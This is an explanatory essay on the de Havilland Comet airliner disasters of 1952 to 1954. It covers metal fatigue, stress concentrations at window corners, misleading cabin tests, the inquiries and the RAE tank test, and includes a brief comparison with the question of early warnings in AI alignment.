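# The De Havilland Comet crashes and failures that appear when engineering enters new territory

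## The Comet, metal fatigue and the question the crashes raise

The de Havilland Comet, a British airliner with four jet engines, was the first jet aircraft to carry passengers on a scheduled service. It first flew on 27 July 1949 and entered service on 2 May 1952. On 10 January 1954 a Comet registered G-ALYP broke up in the air near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. A second, G-ALYY, broke up near Naples on 8 April, killing 21. The official inquiry concluded that the cabin of G-ALYP had burst because of metal fatigue, in which repeated loading cracks metal that could bear a larger steady load. Salvage crews recovered very little of G-ALYY, but the inquiry judged that it had probably failed in the same way.

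The crashes are puzzling because part of a Comet cabin had lasted far longer in a test. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) records that in 1953 the manufacturer repeatedly pressurised and depressurised a 26-foot nose section of the cabin. The skin failed at the corner of a window after 18,000 cycles, each roughly equivalent to one flight. De Havilland wanted the cabin to last about 10,000 flights, so the test suggested it had nearly twice the life it needed. But G-ALYP burst after 1,290 pressurised flights, about an eighth of that target, and G-ALYY after 900.

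### The aircraft and the organisations

De Havilland, which had built only military aircraft during the war, began designing the Comet in September 1946. Jet engines offered speed but gave an economic range only at great height, so the Comet had to cruise above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners of the day. At that height, the cabin had to be kept at the pressure found at 8,000 feet. The difference between the pressure inside and outside, called the working pressure or P, was 8.25 lb per square inch, about 50% more than in other airliners. An aircraft's operating regime is the range of heights, pressures and loads in which its design works. The inquiry found that De Havilland relied on established design methods while "going outside the range of previous experience".

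British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), the state airline, ordered the Comet in January 1947, two and a half years before the prototype flew. The Air Registration Board, a company with powers delegated by the government, set the technical requirements and advised the minister on certificates of airworthiness. Aircraft makers, airlines and insurers each had four seats on its council. The Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE) was a government research centre at Farnborough. Until April 1954 its only role in the Comet had been to advise on fatigue in the wings. After the Naples crash it ran the technical investigation under its director, Sir Arnold Hall. Lord Cohen, a judge, presided over the Court of Inquiry with three expert assessors, who added a short note on metal fatigue to his report.

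### Stress, fatigue and scatter

Stress is the force on a piece of metal divided by the area that bears it. The metal breaks at once when the stress reaches the metal's ultimate strength, which was about 65,000 lb per square inch for the aluminium alloy of the Comet's skin. A static test, which applies a high load once or a few times, shows how close a structure comes to that limit.

Fatigue breaks metal at stresses much lower than those needed to break it in a single loading. A small crack starts where the stress is high and grows a little with each further loading until the remaining metal cannot hold the load. Engineers knew about fatigue before the Comet. The assessors wrote that it had been studied for more than a hundred years, and the metallurgist Paul Withey (2019), in *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters*, lists earlier cases in nineteenth-century railway axles and in military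 aircraft during the Second World War.

Most of the fatigue process happens before a crack is visible. In *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962) described submerging the fuselage of another Comet, G-ALYR, in a water tank and repeatedly raising its cabin to working pressure. At one window they first saw a crack, a fifth of an inch long, after 5,248 cycles. By 6,042 cycles it was more than six inches long and about to spread rapidly. Nearly nine tenths of that window corner's life had passed before they saw a crack, even though they had stripped the paint and knew where to look. They doubted that inspectors in ordinary service would have found such cracks so early.

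The number of load cycles a part survives depends mainly on the stress. According to the assessors, all fatigue follows the rule that the higher the stress relative to the ultimate strength, the sooner the part fails. Steel can endure stress below a certain level indefinitely, but aluminium alloys generally have no such threshold, so an aluminium cabin has a limited life even at moderate stress.

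Engineers were most familiar with fatigue at low stress over many thousands or millions of cycles, as in engines and turbines. They were less familiar with the symptoms of failure at high stress after a few thousand cycles, which was rare because hardly anyone designed a part to have so short a life. A pressure cabin takes one large load per flight, perhaps 10,000 in a working life, so it could look like a structure that hardly moves. The assessors grouped cabins and wings with bridges as "relatively static structures", but added that the principles of design against fatigue applied to these too.

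Fatigue lives also vary between parts built to the same drawing, because one sheet is slightly thinner than another of the same gauge, or one rivet sits a little differently. This variation is called scatter. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report, experience suggested that at high stress the longest life would be at least nine times the shortest. The RAE tested a complete Comet, G-ALYU, in a tank, and its cabin failed after about 3,060 cycles, including its earlier flights. The two lost aircraft had made 900 and 1,290 flights, so the longest of these three lives was a little over three times the shortest, which is unremarkable. If de Havilland's test section, at 18,000 cycles, is included, the ratio rises to twenty. That is consistent with "at least nine", but three short lives and one very long one suggest that the test section differed from the others in some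 way besides chance.

Fatigue lives can also differ because of loading, not just scatter. The first failure in G-ALYR came after about twice as many cycles as G-ALYU had survived. In the tank, G-ALYU's wings were loaded to imitate gusts, while G-ALYR underwent pressure alone. Atkinson and colleagues concluded that loads other than pressure appreciably shorten a cabin's life.

### The stress in the skin and the stress at a window

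Simple arithmetic gives the stress that pressure puts into the skin of a plain tube. Imagine a tube of radius r and skin thickness t, sliced in half along its length. On each inch of length the pressure pushes the halves apart with a force of P × 2r. Two edges of skin hold them together, and each edge carries the stress times the thickness, which makes 2 × stress × t in all. The two forces must balance, so

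stress = P × r ÷ t

Engineers call this the hoop stress, because it runs round the tube like a hoop round a barrel. It tends to open lengthwise cracks, and the first split in G-ALYP did run that way, along the top of the cabin.

The Comet's fuselage was 10 feet 3 inches across, a radius of 61.5 inches. Its skin was 0.028 inches thick in most places and 0.036 inches along the sides, where the windows were. The formula gives a stress of 8.25 × 61.5 ÷ 0.028, or about 18,100 lb per square inch, for the thinner skin and about 14,100 for the thicker skin. Withey did the same calculation in metric units and got the equivalent of 18,600 and 14,200. The general stress that the RAE measured was lower, about 10,000, and he suggests this was because the ribs and stringers (the stiffeners inside the skin) carried some of the load.

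The formula also shows how the new operating regime increased the stress in the skin. For the same radius and skin thickness, 50 percent more pressure produces 50 percent more stress. A thicker skin reduces the stress but adds weight, and the Comet's engines had little thrust to spare.

Even so, 18,100 is only 28 per cent of the ultimate strength. The cabin was less safe than that figure suggests, because the formula describes a tube without holes. Where a window interrupts the skin, the load that the missing metal would have carried passes round the opening and concentrates at the corners. A place where the stress is far above the average is called a stress concentration. The Comet's cabin windows measured 16.6 by 14 inches, with corners rounded to a radius of 3 inches. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, an account by the American aviation regulator, attributes the high local stress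 to this squarish shape, since stress passes more smoothly round the oval windows of later aircraft.

| Place in the cabin, at working pressure | Stress (lb per square inch) | Share of ultimate strength | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General skin, measured | about 10,000 | 15% | Withey |
| Skin along the windows, by the formula | 14,100 | 22% | calculation above |
| General skin, by the formula | 18,100 | 28% | calculation above |
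| Near a window corner, de Havilland's estimate | 28,000 | 43% | Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation |
| Edge of a window on G-ALYU, RAE estimate | 43,000 | 66% | Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation |
| Edge of a window on G-ALYR, highest estimate | 47,700 | 73% | Atkinson and colleagues |

De Havilland's stress estimate is compatible with those for the window edges. The company had calculated the average stress over two or three inches of skin near the corner, which it thought good enough for designing a test specimen. The RAE used strain gauges, which measure how far the metal stretches, and extrapolated over the last short distance to estimate the stress at the very edge. The assessors thought a direct comparison would be misleading. But fatigue begins at a point, and an average over several inches cannot show how high the stress is at the worst point.

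In G-ALYR, every crack began at a rivet hole a little way in from the window's edge, in the rows of rivets that fixed the reinforcement round the window. At the outer row, the stress had already fallen to about 20,000 lb per square inch. Atkinson and colleagues estimated that a sharp-edged hole might raise it again by a factor of perhaps three. That would bring it to roughly 60,000, close to the strength of the metal. The parts that the designers had added to strengthen the window had also introduced stress concentrations.

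The inquiry heard a good deal about which hole or tiny flaw had started the break in G-ALYP. A. J. Murphy, a professor of metallurgy at Birmingham, told the court that he did not think it necessary to pursue "the last final speck". He thought the general stress around the corners was so high that a mild disturbance would have been enough to cause failure at any of several places. He advised lowering the general stress, because a structure can then tolerate the small variations that manufacturing always produces.

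### Three kinds of surprise

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers and users intend. A writer quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten compares it to aviation safety, in which engineers find and remove one cause of crashes after another, including metal fatigue. On the website If Anyone Builds It, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* argues that AI is not a mature enough engineering field to use its warnings in this way. The two disagree about whether fixing failures in weaker AI systems can prepare developers for stronger ones, a question the Comet may help to answer.

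The answer depends partly on why the Comet crashes were a surprise. A failure may come from an unknown mechanism, from a known mechanism in a place where nobody suspects it, or from a defect that a test should have caught but instead concealed. People who cite the Comet often don't distinguish between these.

Engineers already knew about metal fatigue in 1954, though not everything about it. According to the summary of Withey's lecture, the interaction between skin stress and small manufacturing defects was beyond the knowledge of the early 1950s. Engineers also had no accepted way to calculate how fast a crack would grow until the 1960s. But the assessors regarded the principles for designing against fatigue as "widely known and soundly founded", and from what they described, a designer could have concluded that high stress at a window corner meant a short life. John Downer (2010) makes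 a stronger claim about the limits of foresight in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, which studies a different fuselage failure, that of Aloha Airlines Flight 243 in 1988. He proposed the term "epistemic accident" to challenge the assumption that every technical failure implies an error and is in principle foreseeable. The Comet crashes fit this idea less well if someone could have measured the stress at the corners before the aircraft flew, and strain gauges already existed. Lord Cohen nevertheless declined to blame de Havilland for not using them more, given the practice of the time.

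The Comet's designers did not suspect that fatigue mattered in the cabin. Aircraft engineers had come late to the subject. Wanhill, Molent and Barter, in a history of aircraft structures, write that the metal airliners of the 1930s were designed for static strength, with little or no thought of fatigue. Between 1949 and 1951 gusts broke the wings of some transport aircraft unexpectedly early. Designers then accepted that wings needed a repeated loading test, which applies and removes a load many times to find the fatigue life, and de Havilland tested the Comet's wing this way with the RAE's help. For cabins, the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report dates the first recognition that static strength might not be enough to about the middle of 1952, when the Comet was already carrying passengers. There was a reasonable argument for worrying more about the wing. Charles Abell of BOAC,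 who led the committee that examined the fleet after the Elba crash, explained that gusts load a wing far more often than pressure loads a cabin, so his committee thought fatigue much likelier in the wing. Cracks had in fact just appeared in the wing of a prototype under test. But the assessors' rule also took account of the level of stress, which would have directed the committee to the window corners.

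The 18,000-cycle result then made the mistake harder to find than if De Havilland had run no fatigue test on the cabin. The company had tested a section that it had earlier loaded to twice the working pressure, and Hall suggested to the court that this overload had lengthened the section's life. R. H. T. Harper, the company's chief structural engineer, said he had known this was possible but had thought the margin large enough to cover it. After Elba, Harper and the chief designer, R. E. Bishop, still took the 18,000 cycles as removing any doubt about the cabin's fatigue life. Abell's committee called for changes and inspections against fatigue in the wing but none in the cabin, and the Comets returned to passenger service on 23 March 1954, sixteen days before G-ALYY was lost.

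## 1946 to 1953: designing and testing a cabin for twice the usual altitude

De Havilland ended the war with several years' experience of jet fighters and its own engine company. Bishop, the chief designer, told the inquiry that the firm chose to build a jet rather than another version of the conventional airliner. BOAC and the Minister of Supply signed a contract early enough for the factory to start preparing for production long before a prototype flew.

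### Height, pressure and weight

Drag at a given speed falls as the air gets thinner, so a jet that cruises high travels further on the same fuel. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report, the Comet needed the lightest possible structure and equipment, as well as a high cruising altitude, to be profitable. Its four Ghost engines together produced 20,000 lb of static thrust, and its maximum permitted weight was 107,000 lb, so a heavier cabin meant carrying less fuel or fewer passengers.

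The Comet's working pressure, P, resulted from the height at which it flew. The cabin kept the air pressure of 8,000 feet, which is about 10.9 lb per square inch in a standard atmosphere. At 40,000 feet the pressure is about 2.7, and the difference, about 8.2, is close to P. Other pressurised airliners had about two thirds of that, so they must have worked at around 5½ lb per square inch. The Comet also had a larger temperature difference between the cabin and the outside air than they did.

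Such a cabin needed more strength from less metal, and de Havilland used methods it already trusted. It fixed the stringers to the skin with Redux, a metal-to-metal adhesive it had used in the Hornet and the Dove, in place of rivets. The inquiry found virtually no change in the firm's outlook or practice between September 1946 and the first passenger service in May 1952. The designers did add to their methods by deciding to test every part of the cabin structure thoroughly. They also accepted that engineers must check test results against calculation and general experience, because a laboratory seldom reproduces service conditions completely.

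### The belief in twice the working pressure

British rules required a cabin to show no sign of permanent deformation at the proof pressure, 1⅓ P, and allowed the material to reach its ultimate strength at the design pressure, 2 P. The International Civil Aviation Organisation, which sets common standards for its member states, had the same requirements, as did Britain for its military transport aircraft. De Havilland exceeded them by designing for 2½ P and testing the cabin to 2 P.

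| Pressure difference | Multiple of P | lb per square inch |
|---|---|---|
| Working pressure | 1 | 8.25 |
| Proof pressure in the rules | 1⅓ | 11.0 |
| Design pressure in the rules | 2 | 16.5 |
| De Havilland's test of the cabin sections | 2 | 16.5 |
| De Havilland's test of window panels, without failure | about 2.4 | nearly 20 |
| De Havilland's design pressure | 2½ | 20.6 |

De Havilland had two reasons for the higher figures. First, experience with other aircraft had shown that the failure of a window, door or hatch was a serious risk, because it could rapidly empty the cabin of air even if it caused no other damage. Second, the company believed that a cabin that survived 2 P undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service, either from the rise to P on each flight or from the other fluctuating loads.

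The Air Registration Board and other experts shared this belief. The board prepared its requirements with a committee of representatives from aircraft makers, airlines, the Ministry of Supply and the RAE. So most of the people who might have questioned the 2 P rule of thumb had helped write the rules that made it look generous. Makers often set themselves stricter standards than the published ones when they developed a new type, and de Havilland was being careful by the custom of the industry.

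The belief also had a plausible basis. If stress rises in proportion to pressure, a cabin that takes 2 P unharmed should be stressed at P to no more than half of what would break the metal, even at the worst point. But stress stops rising in proportion once the metal at a corner begins to stretch permanently. A second problem is that the belief treated fatigue as something a cabin either suffers or escapes, depending on whether it passes a strength test. An aluminium cabin always has a limited life, so designers needed to know how many flights a given stress allowed, which a static test can't show.

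### The stress estimate and the first tests

De Havilland relied on its average of 28,000 lb per square inch for the stress near the window corners. Its designers did not think any available method could reliably give a closer estimate, and they preferred to test.

In a static test at 2 P, the same skin would carry 56,000 lb per square inch, still below its ultimate strength of about 65,000. On this estimate the metal near a corner would break at about 2.3 P, short of the 2½ P for which the company designed the cabin. De Havilland then tested panels about three feet square, each with a window, and they withstood nearly 20 lb per square inch, or about 2.4 P. The assessors noted that a stiff steel box supported these panels, so they were held differently from the wall of a real cabin, but could not say what difference that made.

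The company also built two large sections of the cabin. The front one, 26 feet long, ran from the nose nearly to the front spar (the main beam of the wing) and had typical windows, hatches and a door. The centre one was 24 feet long and included the large opening where the wing passed through the fuselage. Both needed stiff bulkheads over their open ends to hold pressure.

The engineers applied pressures between P and 2P to the front section about 30 times, and then a pressure slightly above P another 2,000 times. De Havilland ran the 2,000 cycles to check that the cabin was satisfactory as a pressure vessel, and the inquiry accepted that they were not meant as a fatigue test. The result added to the company's confidence.

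This testing was unusually thorough for its day, but nearly all of it checked whether the cabin would burst under a high pressure applied once or a few times. The company had said that engineers must check tests against calculations. At the window corners, however, the only calculation was of an average stress, meant as a preliminary to testing, so it could not serve as an independent check on the test.

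### What aircraft engineers knew about fatigue

According to *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, the first paper on fatigue was published in 1837, but engineers before the Comet still lacked good ways to analyse and test a design for resistance to it. They blamed wartime fatigue failures in military aircraft on poor design, which they thought better stress analysis would fix.

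An Australian crash changed that view among its investigators. In January 1945 a Stinson airliner came down in Victoria in fine weather, killing ten people. Investigators found that a welded joint in the steel tubes connecting the wing had failed from fatigue, and they found a second crack at another joint. The crash showed that ordinary flight loads could break an airliner through fatigue, a possibility engineers had thought remote. F. H. Hooke described what followed in the Aeronautical Research Laboratories' *Aircraft Structural Fatigue* (1977), the proceedings of a Melbourne symposium. Australian researchers wrote to and visited authorities abroad and found that nobody thought it possible to design an aircraft for a specified life.

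H. A. Wills, who led the Australian structures group, set up a programme to study fatigue. In December 1946, three months after de Havilland began the Comet, specialists from several countries contributed to a symposium on fatigue at Melbourne University. Hooke judged that it revealed more ignorance than knowledge. Engineers could not yet design even a simple shaft with a change of diameter to resist fatigue under twisting loads.

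By September 1947 Wills could explain why the danger of fatigue would grow. Designers were working metal at higher stress, aircraft flew faster, and larger airframes responded more strongly to gusts. New alloys also had greater static strength but no better resistance to fatigue. This undermines any rule that relies on static strength, because if a designer uses a stronger alloy to carry a higher stress, the part keeps its margin in a strength test but loses some of its fatigue life.

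Tests on real wings supported the concern. The Australians loaded fourteen wings from the Boomerang fighter at various levels. At low stress the wings lasted about as long as data on riveted joints suggested, but at around 40 per cent of the design ultimate load they lasted only a twentieth of the predicted time. Predictions from small specimens could therefore greatly overstate the life of a complete structure at high loads like those a cabin takes once a flight. Wills repeated his warning in New York in May 1949, two months before the Comet's first flight, in a paper that Britain's Royal Aeronautical Society had invited. His example gave a safe life of 14,900 hours, but two years later an aircraft type in service had a safe life only a fifth as long.

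The public had also met the idea of metal fatigue in *No Highway*, a 1948 novel by Nevil Shute, who had worked as an aircraft engineer. Its scientist hero predicts that fatigue will cause an airliner to crash. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reported that counsel for the Crown cited the novel when he opened the Comet inquiry. A Farnborough text about the investigation, held by the archive Learning on Screen, mentions the film version as something most of the audience would have seen. Shute is sometimes credited with foretelling the Comet crashes, but in his story the tailplane breaks, not the cabin, because he put the failure where engineers of the day could most easily imagine it.

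The closest warning involved de Havilland's own Dove, a small airliner of about 8,500 lb. In October 1951 a Dove crashed near Kalgoorlie in Western Australia after the structure joining its wings failed from fatigue. It had flown more than 9,000 hours, whereas no Dove elsewhere had passed 3,000. When the investigators inspected the Dove they had flown to the site, which was about the same age, they found cracks in the same part. The failed part had met the strength requirements and had no obviously severe stress concentration.

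Australian engineers then calculated that they would have predicted a life of between 3,200 and 15,000 hours from data already available, so an early failure was not surprising. They also calculated that if de Havilland had made the part from an older, weaker alloy and designed it to the same static load factors, it would have lasted three to five times as long, with a negligible increase in weight. Two parts with equal margins in a strength test could therefore have very different fatigue lives, which casts doubt on the belief that passing a test at 2 P guarantees against fatigue.

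De Havilland had put a Dove wing through a fluctuating load test, although no rule required one. According to Hooke's history for the Aeronautical Research Laboratories, it later emerged that the company had already loaded that wing to its design ultimate load in a static test. The static test would have given the wing a longer fatigue life than wings in service had. De Havilland had therefore already made this mistake once, but it isn't clear when anyone noticed, so the Dove test isn't evidence that the company knew of the problem in 1953.

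According to the FAA's account, the Comet had no precursor events because so much of its technology was new. That is right for pressure cabins, where these histories record no earlier fatigue disaster. It is less convincing for an airliner's main structure, where fatigue had already caused fatal crashes of the Stinson and the Dove. But all the lessons came from wing failures, and the staff at Farnborough, who ran fatigue tests on new civil aircraft whenever a specimen became available, had also advised only on the Comet's wings.

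### The draft rules and the test of 1953

The British requirements already included a general rule on fatigue that covered the Comet. The section, revised in January 1948, required the chance of a disastrous fatigue failure of the main structure under repeated loads to be "extremely remote". The FAA suggests that the accidents could be attributed to a failure to comply with this rule. Aerossurance inserts the word "unknowing" when quoting this verdict, which seems fair. The rule set a goal for all aircraft, pressurised or not, and included no warning that a pressure cabin might pass the static tests without meeting it.

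Harper, the chief structural engineer, brought the problem to de Havilland. He sat on the Ministry of Supply's Joint Airworthiness Committee, which was considering fatigue in RAF transport aircraft. In October 1952, five months after the Comet began carrying passengers, the committee's draft requirements kept the static test at 2 P and the proof test at 1⅓ P, and added 10,000 applications of a pressure somewhat above P.

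The Air Registration Board followed with a proposal for civil aircraft in June 1953. The proposal raised the number of pressure applications to 15,000, to cover every pressurisation in an aircraft's life. The extra pressure in each cycle was an allowance for scatter. The board also suggested that riveted joints and the frames of doors and windows might have to be designed to 3 P for a cabin to pass.

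This last suggestion came very close to the Comet's weakness. De Havilland estimated that the skin near a window corner would carry 84,000 lb per square inch at 3 P, far more than the metal could bear. To satisfy the proposal, the designers would have had to cut the stress at working pressure by a little under a quarter, from 28,000 lb per square inch to about 21,700. It is uncertain whether that would have saved the cabin, because rivet holes would still have raised the stress locally, but it would have moved the design in the direction Professor Murphy later recommended to the court. The paper was only a proposal, however, and the Comets were already flying.

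Within weeks, in July 1953, De Havilland reconsidered the cabin, partly to satisfy itself that the aircraft was safe and partly to estimate how long it would last. No Comet had yet flown more than 2,500 hours, or about 800 pressurised flights. The engineers took the front test section, which had already undergone the high pressures of the earlier programme, and raised it to P about 16,000 times. Including 2,000 earlier cycles, the section had undergone 18,000 by September. The FAA's account counts only the second series and so puts the failure at 16,000.

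The crack at the window corner that ended the test had started from a small defect in the skin. De Havilland still took the result as proof of safety with an ample margin. The number of cycles exceeded the 15,000 in the board's proposal, but the company had cycled the section at P, or barely above it, and so left out the additional pressure meant to cover scatter. The whole allowance for variation between cabins therefore had to come from the number of cycles, which was 1.8 times the target life. The crack's location was also informative, because the specimen had broken where the stress was most concentrated, at an opening that had the same shape on every Comet.

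### Unforeseeable, or foreseen too late?

Lord Cohen judged that, given what was known at the time, de Havilland could not be blamed for trusting the static test to guard against fatigue. That verdict is reasonable for the design years, because the company shared the regulator's belief, exceeded the published requirements, and worked when fatigue specialists were still collecting basic data. However, Wills's papers and the Dove both gave reasons to doubt that static strength measures fatigue life. A designer who considered this evidence alongside the high stress near the windows could have suspected by the end of 1951 that the cabin was vulnerable to fatigue, but only by applying to cabins a lesson that everyone had learned from wings.

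The danger was foreseeable after the middle of 1952. A committee that included de Havilland's chief structural engineer had written it down, and by June 1953 a regulator's paper had singled out window frames. Nine months passed between the first draft and the decision to test, while the fleet went on flying. This delay did not make the accidents inevitable, because both of the Comets later lost to fatigue were still intact in September 1953, four months before the first of them broke up near Elba. The Comet that the RAE tested after the accidents failed at about 3,060 cycles, which de Havilland's rig must have passed early in the summer series. If the front section on that rig had behaved like the RAE's aircraft, it would have cracked at less than a third of the target life, while there was still time to ground the fleet.

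## 1952 to 1955: the crashes, the return to service and the inquiry

The first serious Comet accidents happened on the runway and did not involve the cabin. On the evening of 26 October 1952, a BOAC Comet was taking off from Ciampino airport, Rome, in rain and darkness. The captain, Harry Foote, raised the nose at 75 to 80 knots and lifted the aircraft off at 112. One wing dropped, the aircraft began to shake, and it sank back onto the runway without gaining speed. Foote thought the engines were losing thrust and decided to stop. The Comet struck a mound of earth, slid 270 yards and stopped within ten yards of the airport fence. A lot of fuel spilled but did not catch fire, and two passengers had slight injuries.

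The engines had in fact been giving full power. According to the official findings in Aviation Safety Digest's *Take-off accident* (1953), the tail had left scrape marks along the last 650 yards of the runway, so the nose had been far too high. De Havilland's tests had shown that the Comet accelerated well with its nose raised 6 degrees. At 9 degrees part of the wing stalled, meaning air stopped flowing smoothly over it, and the extra drag slowed the aircraft's acceleration. The investigators attributed the accident to the captain's error of judgment.

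Peter Duffey, who had crewed the aircraft's previous flight, disputes this in Flight Safety Australia's *Reprise*. The artificial horizon had no markings showing how far the nose was raised, and the shape of the cockpit windows hid the real horizon. The controls resisted with the same 20 lb of spring force at any speed, so the pilot could not feel the air loads on them. Duffey therefore attributes raising the nose too far to the design. BOAC moved Foote from jets to a propeller-driven freighter.

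On 3 March 1953 a new Comet with 51 flying hours, bound for Sydney, failed to leave the ground at Karachi, ran through a fence and burned. All 11 people on board died, six of them de Havilland engineers. *Crash of a De Havilland DH.106 Comet 1A in Mauripur*, from the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, again gives the cause as a nose lifted too high. It lists as a contributory factor that a pilot with little Comet experience chose to take off at night at the maximum permissible weight. De Havilland's test pilot John Cunningham had already briefed this captain on the Rome accident.

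BOAC then told its crews to keep the nose wheel down for longer and to allow another 1,000 feet of runway. De Havilland gave the wing a drooped front edge, which slightly reduced cruising speed. Australian Aviation's *Profile* links this remedy to both accidents. According to Duffey, certification tests have since included take-offs with the nose deliberately too high.

This was also a hazard of the new aircraft, and de Havilland could fix it because the evidence was good. The Rome crew survived to describe what they had felt, there were marks on the runway, and test pilots could reproduce the fault. Even so, de Havilland changed the wing only after a second crash. Investigators had treated the first as a pilot's mistake, which directed attention to training.

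### Calcutta, 2 May 1953

A year to the day after the first passenger service, Comet G-ALYV broke up in a violent storm six minutes after leaving Calcutta for Delhi, as it climbed towards 7,500 feet. All 43 people on board died. An Indian court reported 24 days later that the structure had failed in a thundersquall, overstressed either by severe gusts or by the pilot overcontrolling or losing control. The archive's *Crash of a De Havilland DH.106 Comet 1A in Dakar*, a page that covers several Comet accidents, adds that investigators at the site found no sign of sabotage, lightning damage or defective material. The court asked for closer study of the wreckage to find which part had failed first. It also suggested giving the pilot more feel through the controls, which Duffey complains was lacking at Rome.

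Lord Cohen saw no sufficient reason to doubt the finding, and the FAA notes that the storm is still the official cause. But doubts persist. Duffey remembers seeing mechanics at Heathrow change Comet tailplanes because of premature cracking, and says that the first piece on the trail of wreckage at Calcutta was a tailplane. The Science Museum's catalogue entry *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks* calls the Elba aircraft the second Comet to crash from metal fatigue, which implies an earlier fatigue crash, though no court has found one.

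The low height makes a burst cabin less likely. In a standard atmosphere the air pressure is 14.7 lb per square inch at sea level and about 11.1 at 7,500 feet. Even if the cabin had still been at sea-level pressure, the difference would have been about 3.6, less than half the working pressure. It is still possible that a gust broke open a fatigue crack in the tail or wing. The published findings do not settle the matter, because the Indian court never identified the part that failed first.

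### Elba and the Abell Committee

G-ALYP, the aircraft that had opened the jet service in 1952, left Rome for London at 9.31 a.m. on 10 January 1954. At 9.50 the crew reported passing the Orbetello beacon. About a minute later, their message to another BOAC aircraft stopped after the words "did you get my". The Comet was probably nearing 27,000 feet, in good weather. Witnesses on Elba saw wreckage fall into the sea, some of it in flames.

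Boats from the island recovered 15 bodies. Pathologists from Pisa found that the victims had died from hitting parts of the aircraft, had injuries from explosive decompression, and had been burned after death. The cabin had therefore lost pressure suddenly, but the pathologists could not tell why from the bodies.

BOAC suspended its Comet services at once. The Minister of Transport and Civil Aviation left the certificates of airworthiness in force, so the aircraft could still legally fly. On 11 January the airline's chairman called a meeting that set up a committee under Charles Abell, with members from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board. It was to decide what changes the Comet needed before BOAC could ask to resume flights.

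The committee listed six possible causes: flutter (a dangerous vibration of the control surfaces), failure of the main structure under abnormally high loads such as those from gusts, faults in the powered flying controls, fatigue, explosive decompression of the cabin, and trouble in the engine installation, chiefly fire.

The committee considered both fatigue and decompression but never connected them. It looked for fatigue mainly in the wing, which gusts load so often and which had cracked near the wheel wells on the prototype after the equivalent of about 6,700 flying hours. For decompression, it looked for damage, such as dents from the steps used to load the aircraft, and for weaknesses in the window panels that de Havilland's tests might have missed. It saw no reason to suspect the main structure of the cabin. Bishop and Harper of de Havilland did not suspect it either, because of the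 18,000-cycle test.

When the committee finished, it still preferred fire as the explanation. It called for many changes to the engines and elsewhere, including steel plate around the turbines in case a blade broke off, although there was no record of a blade failing in this type of engine. The committee had very little wreckage to work from. Abell sent in his report on 17 February, but the engines of G-ALYP did not reach de Havilland's works until 21 March.

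### The return to service

BOAC's chairman passed Abell's report to the minister, who had two bodies to advise him. Lord Brabazon, chairman of the Air Registration Board, wrote that modifications were being made to cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested" as a likely cause. His board saw no reason to keep the Comets out of service once these were complete and flight-tested. The Air Safety Board, a purely advisory panel under Air Chief Marshal Sir Frederick Bowhill, replied on 5 March. It acknowledged that nobody had found a satisfactory cause for the Elba crash. It wrote that a gust could completely account for the Calcutta crash, but it could not rule out some other cause common to both. It still saw no justification for special restrictions. The FAA's account attributes this reply to the minister, but Bowhill wrote it to him.

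The two approvals were not fully independent. Brabazon chaired one board and sat on the other, and both boards relied on a committee that included the manufacturer and the airline. Sir Arnold Hall, whose RAE later found the cause of the crashes, was also a member of the Air Safety Board at the time.

There was a case for resuming flights, and anyone who pauses a technology, AI included, may face a similar one. Witnesses told the inquiry that neither Britain nor other countries grounded an aircraft type because of one unexplained accident. In March nobody expected the navy to raise much more of the aircraft from the sea, so there was no obvious date by which waiting would have produced an answer. The weakness lay in Brabazon's phrase, because changes that cover every imagined cause protect an aircraft only if the real cause is among them, and the committee could not estimate how likely that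 was.

Comets resumed passenger flights on 23 March 1954. On 8 April G-ALYY, on charter to South African Airways, left Rome for Cairo and broke up near Naples. BOAC stopped all Comet flights immediately. On 12 April the House of Commons heard that the minister had withdrawn the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

| | G-ALYP, Elba | G-ALYY, Naples |
|---|---|---|
| Total flying hours | 3,681 | about 2,704 |
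| Pressurised flights | 1,290 | 900 |
| Time from take-off to break-up | about 20 minutes | about 38 minutes |
| Height | about 27,000 feet | at or near 35,000 feet |
| Last pressure test of the cabin to 11 lb per square inch | 11 November 1953 | 15 February 1954 |

According to the report of the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, both cabins had passed a proof test at 1⅓ times the working pressure within about two months before the crashes. Engineers had tested G-ALYP after a repair to its passenger door, and it flew another 474 hours before it crashed. A proof test bursts a cabin only when a crack is already close to its critical length, so a pass showed that the cabin was strong enough that day but gave little idea of how many flights it had left.

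### The tank test

The Minister of Supply told Hall to investigate both accidents using all the RAE's resources. His staff first reviewed the Abell Committee's conclusions. Two aircraft had now broken up while nearing the top of the climb from the same airport. Because the second had the committee's modifications, many of the suspected causes were much less likely. On 18 April, ten days after the Naples crash, Hall decided to test a whole cabin under repeated pressurisation, as one of several lines of inquiry.

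The RAE pressurised the cabin with water because air expands violently as it escapes. A Comet cabin full of compressed air would have exploded like a 500 lb bomb when it split, destroying the evidence of where the break began. Water hardly compresses, so it stores little energy. When the cabin tears, the pressure drops, and engineers can examine the break, repair it and continue the test. The weight of the water would have distorted a cabin standing in the open, so the engineers put the whole cabin inside a tank and filled both together. They then raised the pressure by pumping water from the tank into the cabin.

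The test aircraft, G-ALYU (Yoke Uncle), had made 1,230 pressurised flights with BOAC. From early June, engineers simulated each flight by raising the cabin to working pressure once and lowering it again, while machinery bent the wings to imitate gusts. About every 1,000 flights they raised the pressure to 11 lb per square inch as a proof test. During one of these tests, after about 1,830 simulated flights, the cabin split from the corner of an escape hatch window. Algae in the water had stained part of the broken edge, so the crack had already been open for several cycles, and the extra pressure had made the cabin fail only slightly sooner.

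The tank test did not reproduce some of the loads that add to fatigue in real service, including engine vibration, rough airflow, and the jolts of take-off and landing. Percy Walker, head of the RAE's structures department, suggested that 3,060 flights in the test might equal about 2,500 in service.

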